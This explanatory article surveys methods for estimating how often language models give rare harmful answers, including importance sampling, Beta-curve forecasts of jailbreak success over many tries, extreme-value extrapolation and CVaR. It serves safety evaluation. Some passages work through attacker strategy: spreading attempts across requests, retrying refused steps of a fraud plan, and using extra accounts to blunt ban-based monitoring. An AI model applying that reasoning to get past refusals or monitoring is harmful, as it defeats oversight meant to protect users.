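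Importance sampling gave mixed results on a rarer event. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories would continue one opening with toxic text, which happened about once in 80,000 responses. With 14,336 responses per run, importance sampling gave an estimate of zero in only 11% of runs, whereas plain sampling would do so in about 84%. But its estimates varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.000037 compared with the 0.000029 expected from plain sampling. A few very large importance weights would explain both the small share of zeros and the larger spread.

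The weighted ensemble method samples only from the real model. It pauses a batch of partly written responses at intervals, groups them by how likely they seem to end in harm, and copies or drops responses within each group while keeping the group's total weight the same. For example, suppose that 2 of 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01, seem likely to end in harm. The method might replace them with 50 copies that each have a weight of 0.0004 and continue independently. If five of those copies end in harm, and no other responses do, the estimated probability of harm is their total weight, 0.002. The method is unbiased however the groups are chosen. With its best settings on the toxic-story test, it was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

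Yang and colleagues report much larger gains on events whose true probabilities they could establish independently. They tested more than 300 events on two models, the larger with 2.6 billion parameters. For events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, their altered models were on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after counting the computation used to train them. On the smaller model, each estimate used 128 responses, and 95% of the estimates for events rarer than 10^-7 were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The events concerned whether certain tokens appeared in the text, which a program can check without error, so they are easier to measure than harm. Importance sampling can therefore estimate probabilities far below 0.0001, though only to within roughly an order of magnitude.

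### What the altered model leaves out

An altered model that readily helps with fraud may still rarely encourage a distressed user to hurt themselves. If the real model sometimes does so, that harm is like response B in the example above. The same problem appears when researchers widen the definition of harm after sampling. Liu and colleagues first estimated the probability of a highly toxic story with an error of only 3%. They then lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same responses. The true probability rose to 0.00029, but the estimate rose only to 0.00012. The better versions of the weighted ensemble stayed within about 2% of the true probability, because their text generation had never been biased toward the old definition.

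Judge errors also distort the estimate more when responses carry weights. Suppose p is 0.000001 and the altered model refuses half the time, while the real model almost always refuses. A refusal then has an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 1,000 responses, the estimate rises by 0.002, which is 2,000 times p. A tester can catch such errors by reading the flagged responses with the largest weights, which are usually few.

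Importance sampling also requires access that outsiders rarely have. Angell and colleagues needed the target model's weights (its learned parameters) to make the altered version. The developer of a closed commercial model could do the same, but an independent tester would need the developer's help. Angell and colleagues suggest looking for methods that need only token probabilities and the ability to supply the first words of the model's answer.

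Long outputs are even harder, because a response's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose the natural logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 400 tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 1, and if it follows a bell curve, D is about 1.7. Over 40,000 tokens, a plausible length for an agent's run, the standard deviation is 10 and D exceeds 10^43. Switching to the real model after the opening keeps the weights steady, but it won't make harm more common if the dangerous decision comes thousands of tokens later. For conversations with several turns, Angell and colleagues propose simulating the user, but the estimate then also depends on how realistic the simulation is.

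### The probability of one fixed text

An approach that takes much less computation is to write one harmful answer in advance and calculate the model's probability of giving it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* for requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The calculation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling, which made it practical to score very large numbers of requests.

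If the text really is harmful, its probability is a lower bound on p, because p is the total probability of all harmful responses. The bound can be far below p. If a model gives the dangerous information half the time, in a million equally likely wordings, p is 0.5 but each wording has a probability of only 0.0000005. Comparisons between models can also mislead, since one model may score higher merely because the tester's phrasing is closer to its style.

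Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of a single revealing keyword, given the words before it in the fixed text. This yields higher numbers, but it isn't a lower bound on p. The model might choose the keyword 90% of the time once it has written the preceding words, yet write those words only once in a million answers. The measure is suited to cases where an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer. The researchers acknowledge that repeated sampling comes closer to measuring what they want to know, but they mostly used the other measures because they take less compute. Angell and colleagues present importance sampling as a replacement for such hand-written targets.

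### A chain of rewritten endings

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from statistical physics that works on the unaltered model. It uses a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. At each step, the researcher cuts a complete response at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and scores both versions for the property of interest. If the new version scores higher, it replaces the old one. If it scores lower, it replaces the old one with probability e^(b × change in score), where b sets how strongly the chain favours high scores. With b = 1, a new version that scores 2 points lower is kept 13.5% of the time.

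In the long run, the chain visits each response y in proportion to P(y) × e^(b × score). The researcher can recover the real probabilities by weighting each visited response in proportion to e^(-b × score). Dorman and colleagues estimated the unknown constant of proportionality by combining chains run at several values of b with ordinary samples.

The researchers tested the method on a model with 8 million parameters, also trained on children's stories, and measured how hard its text was to read rather than how harmful it was. With about 400 million tokens for each method, the chains found events orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling did. Some of the hardest texts were nonsense about a character named Trurururu, with the same syllable repeated dozens of times. Doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates for rare texts by nearly their full value, so the researchers trust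 these estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

Dorman and colleagues point out that their approach needs only the model's completions, so outsiders could use it on a commercial model, though the service would have to let them resume a partly written answer. But the chain needs a score that rises gradually, as readability does and harm often doesn't. If a judge scores every refusal 0 and every harmful answer 1, the chain has nothing to guide it until it reaches a harmful answer by chance. Yang and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, found that this one produced no hits on events with verified probabilities below about 0.00001. They blame its small edits, which seldom lead from one cluster of texts to another.

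### Rare prompts instead of rare responses

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use similar language for a different quantity, the probability that a randomly drawn prompt makes a particular token the model's most probable output. Because they decode greedily, each prompt either produces that token or doesn't. Their probability therefore describes a population of prompts and doesn't measure the chance that a fixed prompt will produce harm on a later try.

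One study tested three small models on eight kinds of artificial prompt, with target tokens whose probabilities ranged from 10^-9 to 10^-5. It took its reference values for these probabilities from about 4.3 billion random prompts per model and kind, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. Importance sampling, applied to the prompts, gave the best estimates. The second-best approach fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary prompts and extrapolated to the rare event. Plain sampling did worse than both.

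Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if it finds examples of the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that searches over prompts often find no examples for the rarest targets, which makes the estimate zero. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. A search for such an input would fail, but anyone who understood the function could treat its outputs as random and calculate the probability directly. Nobody yet understands a large language model well enough to do the same for harmful answers.

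## Can a small test predict risk at deployment scale?

A safety test covers a few thousand prompts at most, while users of a popular model can send billions a day. Even a tester who knew p exactly for every test prompt would have to extrapolate in two directions. Users may repeat the tested requests more often than the tester did, and the added risk depends on how many of those requests have a very small p, because they produce harm only after many tries. Users will also send prompts that the tester never tried, and that risk depends on how high p can rise among untested prompts.

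### More tries at the same requests

SABER, Feng and colleagues' method for extrapolating to more tries, assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across requests. The distribution's shape depends on two numbers, α and β, and its average is α/(α + β). The mixed model from earlier sections has α = 0.1 and β = 0.9.

Suppose a randomly chosen request has produced j harmless answers and no harmful one. This makes a low p more likely, and the updated curve is Beta(α, β + j). The next answer is therefore harmless with probability

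1 - α/(α + β + j)

Multiplying these probabilities for j = 0 up to k - 1 gives the share of requests still unbroken after k tries, meaning that they have not yet produced harm. When j is large, each factor is close to 1 - α/j. The quantity j^(-α) shrinks by almost the same factor when j increases by one, so the unbroken share falls in proportion to k^(-α):

share unbroken after k tries ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(-α)

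Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For text augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted values are α = 0.37 and β = 2.14. The constant in front is then 1.254, and 1,000^(-0.37) is 0.0776, so the attack should still have failed on about 9.7% of requests after 1,000 tries. The predicted ASR@1,000 is 90.3%, and the measured figure was 92.6%.

| Attack and target | α | β | ASR@1 from the fit | ASR@1,000 from the fit | Measured ASR@1,000 |
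|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| Text augmentation, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 90.3% | 92.6% |
| Text augmentation, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 14.31 | 5% | 96.8% | 97.6% |

A small α means that the remaining requests fall slowly. Halving the unbroken share takes about 76 times as many tries when α is 0.16, but only 2.4 times as many when it is 0.81. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow rapidly, which contradicts their own formula.)

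### Fitting the curve

To estimate α and β, the tester draws n responses to each request and counts the harmful ones. A computer then finds the values that make the full set of counts most probable.

With one response per request, the data determine only the average p, α/(α + β), so the search has no unique answer. If 10% of answers are harmful, Beta(0.01, 0.09), Beta(0.1, 0.9) and Beta(1, 9) all fit equally well, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 tries is 14%, 41% and 92%, respectively.

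A second response to each prompt supplies the missing information. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), which derives the same zero-success formula for models that attempt a problem repeatedly, notes that two attempts at one problem share only the success rate, p. Their covariance (how far they tend to succeed or fail together) therefore equals the variance of p. For a Beta curve with average μ, this variance is μ(1 - μ)/(α + β + 1). In the mixed model, both answers to a request are harmful 5.5% of the time, compared with 1% if the two verdicts were independent. The covariance is the difference, 0.045. Setting it equal to 0.09/(α + β + 1) gives α + β = 1, and since α is a tenth of that sum, α = 0.1.

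Without the Beta assumption, the same pairs of answers are consistent with a 100-try risk anywhere from 18% to 99%, as an earlier section showed. The narrower prediction comes from the assumed shape of the curve, so its accuracy has to be checked against real counts.

### From 100 tries to 1,000

Feng and colleagues tested their forecasts on the 159 requests and 12 combinations of attack, target and judge described earlier. They predicted ASR@1,000 from 100 attempts per request and measured the true rates with 10,000. Their preferred version starts from the share of requests measured as unbroken after 100 attempts and takes only α from the fit. For text augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted curve leaves 22.7% of requests unbroken after 100 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts multiplies this share by 10^(-0.37), or 0.43, which again leaves about 9.7%.

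The abstract reports a mean error of 1.66 percentage points for the new method and 12.04 for the plug-in estimate. The introduction gives 1.25 for the new method, but the 12 errors in the results table average 1.66, so the abstract is right. The new method's error is much smaller, though the plug-in estimate is known to be biased downward.

The remaining errors also tend to understate the risk. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, two were too high and one was exact. The largest error was a prediction of 82.5% when the measured rate was 88.6%. That six-point gap is large relative to the share of requests that failed to get a harmful answer, which was 11.4% rather than the predicted 17.5%.

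The same formula can also be rearranged to predict how many tries an attack needs to break 95% of requests. In three cases, predictions based on 200 tries per request were 466 (the true number was 484), 382 (true number 320) and 197 (true number 223). These are short extrapolations. In the last case, the attack reached 95% only 23 tries after the 200 used for the prediction.

Dividing the budget differently had little effect. With about 8,000 attempts in total, the mean error was 2.15 points for 159 requests with 50 tries each and 2.27 points for 40 requests with 200 tries each. With about 800 attempts, it was between 3.0 and 3.5 points. (The paper's table states totals ten times as large, which don't match its own numbers of requests and tries.)

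Because each attempt redrew the attack prompt as well as the response, p here is an average over the prompts an attack might produce for one request. If a tester fixed one attack prompt per request and resampled only the response, p would vary at least as much across requests, because some prompts work better than others. The fitted α and β therefore don't apply to a test that repeats fixed prompts. The experiments also don't show whether a Beta curve would fit such a test as well.

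### What 100 tries can't distinguish

Of the 12 combinations, nine passed a statistical check of the Beta assumption, two failed and one was marginal. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits to borderline results or to too many requests with success rates close to 0 or 1. The predictions for the two that failed were still off by no more than 2.3 points, and the six-point error came from the marginal one.

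Such a check has little power to test the part of the curve that matters most for long extrapolations. Over 100 tries, a request with a p of 0.001 produces no harm 90% of the time and one with a p of 0.0001 produces none 99% of the time, so the two look almost the same. Over 1,000 tries, the first has a 63% chance of producing harm and the second only 10%. The data give little information about how many requests of each kind there are, so the prediction depends largely on the shape of the Beta curve.

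A Beta curve gives no weight to requests with a p of exactly zero, so the formula predicts that every request will eventually break. This is strictly true of a model that samples from an unrestricted softmax, but a system may also have a separate filter that blocks some requests every time. Feng and colleagues extend the formula to include a share π of requests that never break, so ASR@k levels off at 1 - π.

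After 1,000 tries, ADV-LLM had still failed on about a quarter of the requests to GPT-4.1-mini. The original formula predicts that 8% would remain unbroken after a million tries. But if a filter made 20% of the requests impossible to break, at least that many would remain however long the attacker continued. The authors don't report fitting the extended version, and it would be hard to distinguish a p of zero from a p of 0.0001 with only 100 tries.

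### Spreading the tries over many requests

The risk depends on how an attacker divides his attempts among requests, as well as on how many he makes. With the values fitted for text augmentation against GPT-4.1-mini, an attacker who makes 20 attempts at one randomly chosen request has a 60% chance of getting a harmful answer. If he instead makes one attempt at each of 20 random requests, his chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 96%, because he doesn't risk using all his attempts on a request that rarely produces one.

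If all the attacker's requests come from the population the tester sampled, the tester can predict the second result from the average p alone. A sample's average is usually close to its population's. When Feng and colleagues fitted their curve to only 80 of the 159 requests, the mean error for the full set rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 requests it rose to 2.9. The most dangerous prompt in a large population is much harder to predict, because a small test will probably not include it.

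### Three measures for a large number of prompts

Jones and colleagues forecast what will happen when a model receives n prompts, using a test of m prompts from the same source, where m is much smaller than n. They define three measures of risk:

- Worst-query risk is the highest p among the n prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose p exceeds a chosen threshold.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of the n prompts once.

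If 10,000 prompts all have a p of 0.0001, the worst-query risk is 0.0001, and the behaviour frequency is zero because no prompt exceeds a threshold of 0.5. Yet the aggregate risk is 63%, because many small chances add up. Replacing one of them with a prompt whose p is 0.6 raises the worst-query risk to 0.6 and the behaviour frequency to one in 10,000, but raises the aggregate risk only to 85%.

All three can be calculated from the distribution of p across prompts. The highest values of p are hard to estimate because a test of 1,000 prompts will probably not include a prompt that occurs once in 100,000.

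### A line through the ten highest scores

To extend the top of the spread, Jones and colleagues convert each p into a score:

ψ = -log(-log p)

With natural logarithms, a p of 0.0001 has a score of -2.22 and a p of 0.5 has a score of 0.37. The score rises without limit as p approaches 1, so a straight line through the scores cannot predict a probability above 1.

The tester sorts the prompts by score and estimates the share of prompts that reach each of the ten highest scores. In a test of 1,000 prompts, about one in 1,000 reaches the top score and one in 100 reaches the tenth highest. He then plots the logarithm of this share against the score, fits a straight line to the ten points, and extends it to a share of one in n. He converts the score at that point back into a probability, which is the forecast of the worst-query risk.

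Suppose that the tenth-highest p in the test is 0.00001, the highest is 0.0001, and the line passes through both. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 reduces -log p from 11.5 to 9.2, a fall of a fifth. A straight line means that each further tenfold step reduces it by another fifth:

| Number of prompts | -log p | Forecast of the highest p |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 9.21 | 0.0001 |
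| 10,000 | 7.37 | 0.0006 |
| 100,000 | 5.89 | 0.003 |
| 1 million | 4.72 | 0.009 |
| 1 billion | 2.41 | 0.09 |

In this example, a tester who never saw a prompt that produces harmful answers more than 0.01% of the time would expect a billion prompts to include one that produces them about 9% of the time.

Using a straight line assumes a particular shape for the tail. In extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three families of curves under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this plot. They support this choice by analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training, and by observing that the measured tails often look straight.

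### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the tests concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information and used the stand-ins for p described in the previous section. The researchers compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Each error below is the typical factor by which a forecast missed, calculated from the average error on a logarithmic scale.

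| Measure | Stand-in for p | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Probability of one fixed harmful text | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Behaviour frequency | Probability of one revealing keyword | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Aggregate risk | Probability of one fixed harmful text | 19-fold | 330-fold |

For worst-query risk, the tests had 100 to 1,000 prompts and the simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within one order of magnitude of the actual risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the test had 900 prompts and the deployment had 90,000.

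A minority of very bad forecasts would explain why the typical error was 47-fold even though 72% of forecasts came within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same set of forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A developer with a single forecast cannot easily tell whether it is one of these.

The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues point out that an unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the forecast tends to overestimate, which is the better error for a safety decision. They also found that the overestimate grew as they extrapolated further.

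Only a smaller experiment, with Claude 3.5 Haiku, used repeated sampling. It had 10,000 prompts for each substance and 100 or 500 responses per prompt, and a response counted if it contained the substance's keyword. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of three for simply assuming that the deployment's highest p would equal the test's. When no prompt in the test had a p above 0.5 but one in the deployment did, the method predicted this correctly 75% of the time.

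This is encouraging, because sampled responses are closer to what users see than the probability of a fixed text is. But the deployments were at most 100 times larger than the tests. Searching for a keyword is also a crude way to judge harm, and it would count a refusal that contained the word as harmful. The highest of many observed frequencies also tends to overstate the true maximum, as an earlier section explained. That bias affects both the forecast and the figure it is checked against, so the two could agree and both be too high.

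A frequency of zero has no score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. When fewer than ten prompts had produced the keyword after 100 responses each, the researchers raised the number of responses to 500 per prompt. For a well-trained model and a serious harm, even 500 responses per prompt might include no harmful ones. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as one solution. Another is to stop sampling early from prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten.

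### New wordings of familiar requests

Angell and colleagues replaced the stand-ins with importance-sampling estimates of p. They used a random 30% of their 7,725 rewordings as a test set to predict the worst-query risk in the other 70%.

Their method estimates the risk directly from the test prompts, without fitting a curve to the tail of the distribution. If F is the share of test prompts whose p is at or below a threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is 1 - F^n. For example, if 2 of 2,318 test prompts exceed it, 1,000 new prompts have a 58% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions closely matched the results in the larger set at several thresholds.

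The random split makes this an easy test, because almost every request in the larger set also had rewordings in the test set. The chance that all 25 rewordings of a request landed in the larger set is 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500. The result shows that a sample of wordings can predict the risk from other wordings of the same requests. Testing whether it can predict the risk from new requests would require keeping all 25 rewordings of each request on the same side of the split.

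The method also can't predict values of p above the highest one in the test. If no test prompt exceeds the threshold, F is 1 and the predicted risk is zero for any number of new prompts. But after 2,318 independent prompts without an exceedance, the true share above the threshold could still be as high as 0.13% at 95% confidence. At that share, 1,000 new prompts would have a 73% chance of including at least one exceedance. The real uncertainty is larger because rewordings of one request tend to resemble each other, so they aren't independent. Jones and colleagues avoid the automatic zero by assuming a shape for the tail, but that assumption may be wrong.

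### When the line bends

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the straight-line forecast on prompts labeled "toxic" that real users had sent to a chatbot. The risk score was the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

In one example, Schwarzer and Niekum used 250 prompts to predict the highest score among 2,050 others. Although the second set was only about eight times larger, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. They chose it to illustrate a large error, and it was the ninth-largest underestimate in 40 sets of prompts. An offensive first word is also not the same as serious harm. Still, the forecasts were too low in eleven models, which is strong evidence that the overestimates Jones and colleagues reported can't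 be relied on as a safety margin.

They trace the error to three causes, the first being chance in which prompts the test includes. The usual way of plotting the scores puts the probability that a prompt reaches the highest of m scores at 1 in m + 1, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, the probability is lower. This typically makes the forecast too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates.

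The second cause is curvature. The forecast is too low if the scores climb faster than a straight line as prompts become rarer, and too high if they climb more slowly. Ten points from a small test can look straight even if the trend bends beyond the range they cover.

The third is a kind of prompt that the test lacks. In the example above, the line predicted a highest p of 0.009 among a million prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in a language the developer neglected in safety training, and each of these prompts has a p of 0.5. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of including none of them, but a million prompts would include about 100. Even if the line described every other prompt accurately, the forecast would be too low by a factor of more than 50.

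A better curve can't fix this because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, if a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, a forecaster who sees only the common inputs can't predict the rare scores. They propose changing the model instead, by training it so that forecasts from small samples of prompts match the highest scores in large samples. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, the median reduction was a factor of 3.3, so the error itself shrank by a little less than half. The training presumably helps most with the kinds of prompts in its large samples.

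### Different users, attackers and models

Both kinds of extrapolation assume that the deployment resembles the test in everything except size. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the prompts change, and they leave that to future work. They suggest building tests from past usage or a small trial release, which would at least use real prompts.

A change in the mix of users can raise the worst-case risk as much as a larger deployment would. If the risky prompts in the example become ten times as common, the worst p expected among 100,000 prompts rises from 0.003 to 0.009, the figure originally forecast for a million. A developer who knew the new mix could allow for this. An attacker who revises prompts after each refusal is harder to allow for, because he isn't drawing from a fixed population and may reach a prompt that ordinary users wouldn't send in a billion tries.

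*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often prompts from an artificial source make a model produce extremely long or repetitive text. The method works in stages instead of extending a curve. At each stage it keeps the most severe cases and generates similar prompts, then it multiplies the shares kept to estimate the probability. If it keeps a tenth at each of three stages, the estimate is 0.001. The researchers tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and needed as few as 200 responses for an estimate. The estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts as well as with the model, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in actual use. They decoded greedily, so the probabilities reflect randomness in the choice of prompt and not in the sampling of responses.

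Large samples are still needed when the prompts are realistic. OpenAI's simulation of deployment estimates how often behaviours occur on prompts like those of real users, but according to Eshra and colleagues, it also loses precision when the behaviours are rare enough.

A new version of the model can invalidate a forecast even if the users stay the same. Feng and colleagues describe α and β as properties of a particular set of requests, attack, model and judge. With the same requests, attack and judge, α for ADV-LLM was 0.16 against GPT-4.1-mini and 1.44 against Llama 3.1 8B. Two versions of one model will usually differ less than these two models, but the developer can't tell from the old α how much they differ, so the small test has to be repeated after each update, including changes to filters or decoding settings.

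Jones and colleagues also propose running the forecast continuously while the model is in use. The highest p seen so far would show how close the model has come to a failure, and the developer would update the line with each day's prompts. This would catch gradual changes in what users send, if the developer can estimate p for enough of the incoming prompts. It would not warn of a new kind of prompt that produces harm the first time someone sends it.

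## Which measure of risk should a safety claim use?

Even a developer who knew p for every prompt would have to reduce thousands of probabilities to one or two numbers for a safety claim. The developer could average them, calculate the risk over repeated tries, or look only at the worst prompts. These measures can rank the same models in opposite orders.

### The worst share of outcomes

Besides expected harm and the k-try risk, two measures come from finance. Value at risk is a quantile of harm, the score at which the worst share q of responses begins. With q = 2%, it is the lowest score that at least 98% of responses don't exceed. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average score within that worst share.

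Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed that CVaR is the smallest value this expression takes as t varies:

t + E[max(H - t, 0)] / q

H is the harm score of one response, and E is the average over all responses. The minimum occurs when t is the quantile, so CVaR is the quantile plus the average amount by which the worst responses exceed it.

The three invented prompts from an earlier section show how the measures differ. For the first, 20% of answers score 0.25. For the second, 8% score 0.5 and 1% score 1. For the third, 5% score 1. All other answers score 0.

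| Measure | First prompt | Second prompt | Third prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected maximum of 10 tries | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Quantile, q = 10% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, q = 10% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Quantile, q = 2% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 |
| CVaR, q = 2% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

With q = 10%, the quantile is zero for the two prompts that can produce the most harmful answers, because fewer than a tenth of their answers are harmful at all. CVaR is the better choice for graded harm because it includes how bad the outcomes beyond the cutoff are, which the quantile leaves out.

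When harm is scored yes or no, CVaR adds very little. Suppose that p is 0.1% and q is 1%. Out of 10,000 responses, the worst 100 contain all ten harmful ones and 90 harmless ones, so their average is 0.1. In general, harmful responses make up p/q of the worst share if p is smaller than q, and all of it otherwise:

CVaR = min(1, p/q)

When p is below q, this measure is expected harm multiplied by a constant, so it ranks prompts exactly as p does. When p is above q, every prompt gets the same score. With q = 1%, a prompt that fails 2% of the time is rated as badly as one that always fails. The quantile is even cruder, because it is 0 when p is at most q and 1 when p exceeds q. With the same q, a prompt that fails 0.99% of the time scores 0 and one that fails 1.01% of the time scores 1, though no practical test could tell them apart.

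One response per prompt can't measure either quantity. The CVaR estimate from a single yes/no verdict is 0 or 1 whatever q is, so it averages p, while the true value in the example is 100 times as large. More responses reduce this bias, but no fixed number removes it. Kolmogorov showed that a fixed number of yes/no verdicts can give an unbiased estimate only of a polynomial in p, and min(1, p/q) isn't a polynomial because it has a kink at p = q.

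*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) brought measures of this kind to language models. The method calculates upper bounds on quantities such as CVaR from a sample of scored responses, then uses the bounds to choose the instructions a developer deploys a model with.

A worst share of prompts is a different matter from a worst share of responses. The three models with an average p of 10% make the difference plain:

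| Model | Average p | Average p in the worst tenth of prompts | Average 100-try risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Mixed | 10% | 67% | 41% |
| Even | 10% | 10% | 99.997% |

The two models rank in opposite order in the last two columns. A developer concerned about the worst prompts will prefer the even model, while the all-or-nothing model will appeal to one concerned about persistent users. A claim about "worst-case risk" is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies whether the worst case is over prompts or over tries.

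### Matching the measure to the harm

Some harms, such as abusive replies and bad medical advice, add up across users, so ten harmful answers are about ten times as bad as one. A suitable measure for these harms is the expected number of harmful answers, which is the number of queries times the average p. With a million queries and an average p of one in a million, the expected number is one, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63% if the answers are independent. With ten million queries, the expected number rises to ten, but the chance of at least one rises only to 99.995%, which understates the increase in harm.

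An expected count can also mislead if the queries share a flaw. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that an update has raised p to 0.0001 for all users, and a 99% chance that p is zero. The average is still one in a million, and the expected count for a million queries is still one. But they will most likely see no harmful answers, and have a 1% chance of seeing about a hundred. If a hundred failures at once would be a disaster, the developer needs to know the spread of the total as well as its mean. CVaR is useful here because the total is no longer a yes/no outcome. The worst 1% of cases average 100 harmful answers.

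For other harms, one success is enough. If a model gives someone working instructions for a weapon, that person can use them repeatedly and pass them on. The k-try risk suits this case, but k should count the tries of everyone who might share the result. If p is 0.00001, one attacker who tries 100 times has a 0.1% chance of success. If a thousand attackers each try 100 times, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

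A similar question arises within a single conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests of the company's new flagship model, including a set that simulates long conversations about mental health and self-harm. The published score for this set is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. If 99% of messages comply and violations are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has a 39.5% chance of including at least one violation. Violations probably cluster in certain conversations, which would lower that figure, but for a vulnerable user the share of conversations without any violation matters more than the share of compliant messages.

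All-of-k success suits uses that need reliability. Suppose a fraudster wants a model to carry out a plan of 20 steps, and it complies with each step half the time. If a single refusal ends the attempt, the plan succeeds about once in a million runs. If he can try each step up to five times, each step succeeds with probability 1 - 0.5^5, or 96.9%, and the whole plan succeeds 53% of the time. A low all-of-k figure is reassuring only if something prevents retries.

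### Do worst-case measures ask too much?

One objection to the k-try risk is that enough tries defeat almost any model, so a measure that allows them can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. The strongest evidence for this comes from prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. It also reports that OpenAI admitted in December that the problem may never be fully solved.

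But those figures also show that some scenarios take more attempts to break than others. If every attack on Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time. The measured figure was 63%, so many scenarios withstood far more attempts than the average suggests. A k-try risk at k = 100 still separates models on this benchmark, and if it stopped doing so, a tester could report a smaller k. The objection does hold against a claim with no limit on tries, because that worst case is the same for nearly every model.

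A second objection is practical. Tries cost money, and the provider can watch for them. Beyer and colleagues point out that generating many weak prompts cheaply may save an attacker time and money, but that providers could more easily filter out a large number of very similar prompts. The k-try formula leaves this out, but it is easy to add. Suppose each failed attempt gets the attacker's account banned with probability d. On each attempt he succeeds with probability p, is banned with probability (1 - p)d, and otherwise tries again, so his chance of ever succeeding is

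p / (p + (1 - p)d)

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding, an attacker who is never banned will succeed eventually. If each attempt also has a probability d = 5% of getting him banned, his chance of ever succeeding drops to 17%. This monitoring would protect users more than cutting p tenfold without monitoring, because a patient attacker still succeeds eventually when p is 0.001.

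The protection weakens if the attacker can open new accounts. With ten accounts and the same d, his chance is back up to 84%. The protection disappears if the developer has released the model's weights, because he can then run the model on his own machine. The choice of k should therefore depend on how the model is deployed. Ten tries may be more than enough for a closely monitored service, while ten thousand may be too few for an open model.

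The value of p may also change between attempts on a monitored service. OpenAI says it has trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. If early attempts trigger the flag, p is lower for later ones, and the k-try formula, which assumes a constant p, overstates the risk. A test that sends all k attempts from unflagged accounts would not measure this protection.

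The third objection is that a response marked as harmful may give little real help. Instructions for a weapon can be wrong, incomplete, or available in any library. This is a good reason to use a strict judge and to have experts read the worst answers. OpenAI partly addresses the objection in its tests with repeated attacks by scoring each response on whether it could meaningfully facilitate harm. But the objection gives little reason to measure only averages, because a judge that overrates useless answers inflates ASR@1 too.

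A worst case can also be useful when no one knows how often it occurs. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt some red-teaming from their criticism because it serves as an "existence proof", showing that a failure is possible and what it looks like. A developer who finds one prompt that makes the model reveal a user's password should fix the fault before estimating how often it occurs.

### What averages conceal

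A low average rate of harm can conceal a high risk to a few people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model responded harmlessly to single harmful requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, and that most of the decline came from requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, the model improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. A single average over these categories might have shown no change.

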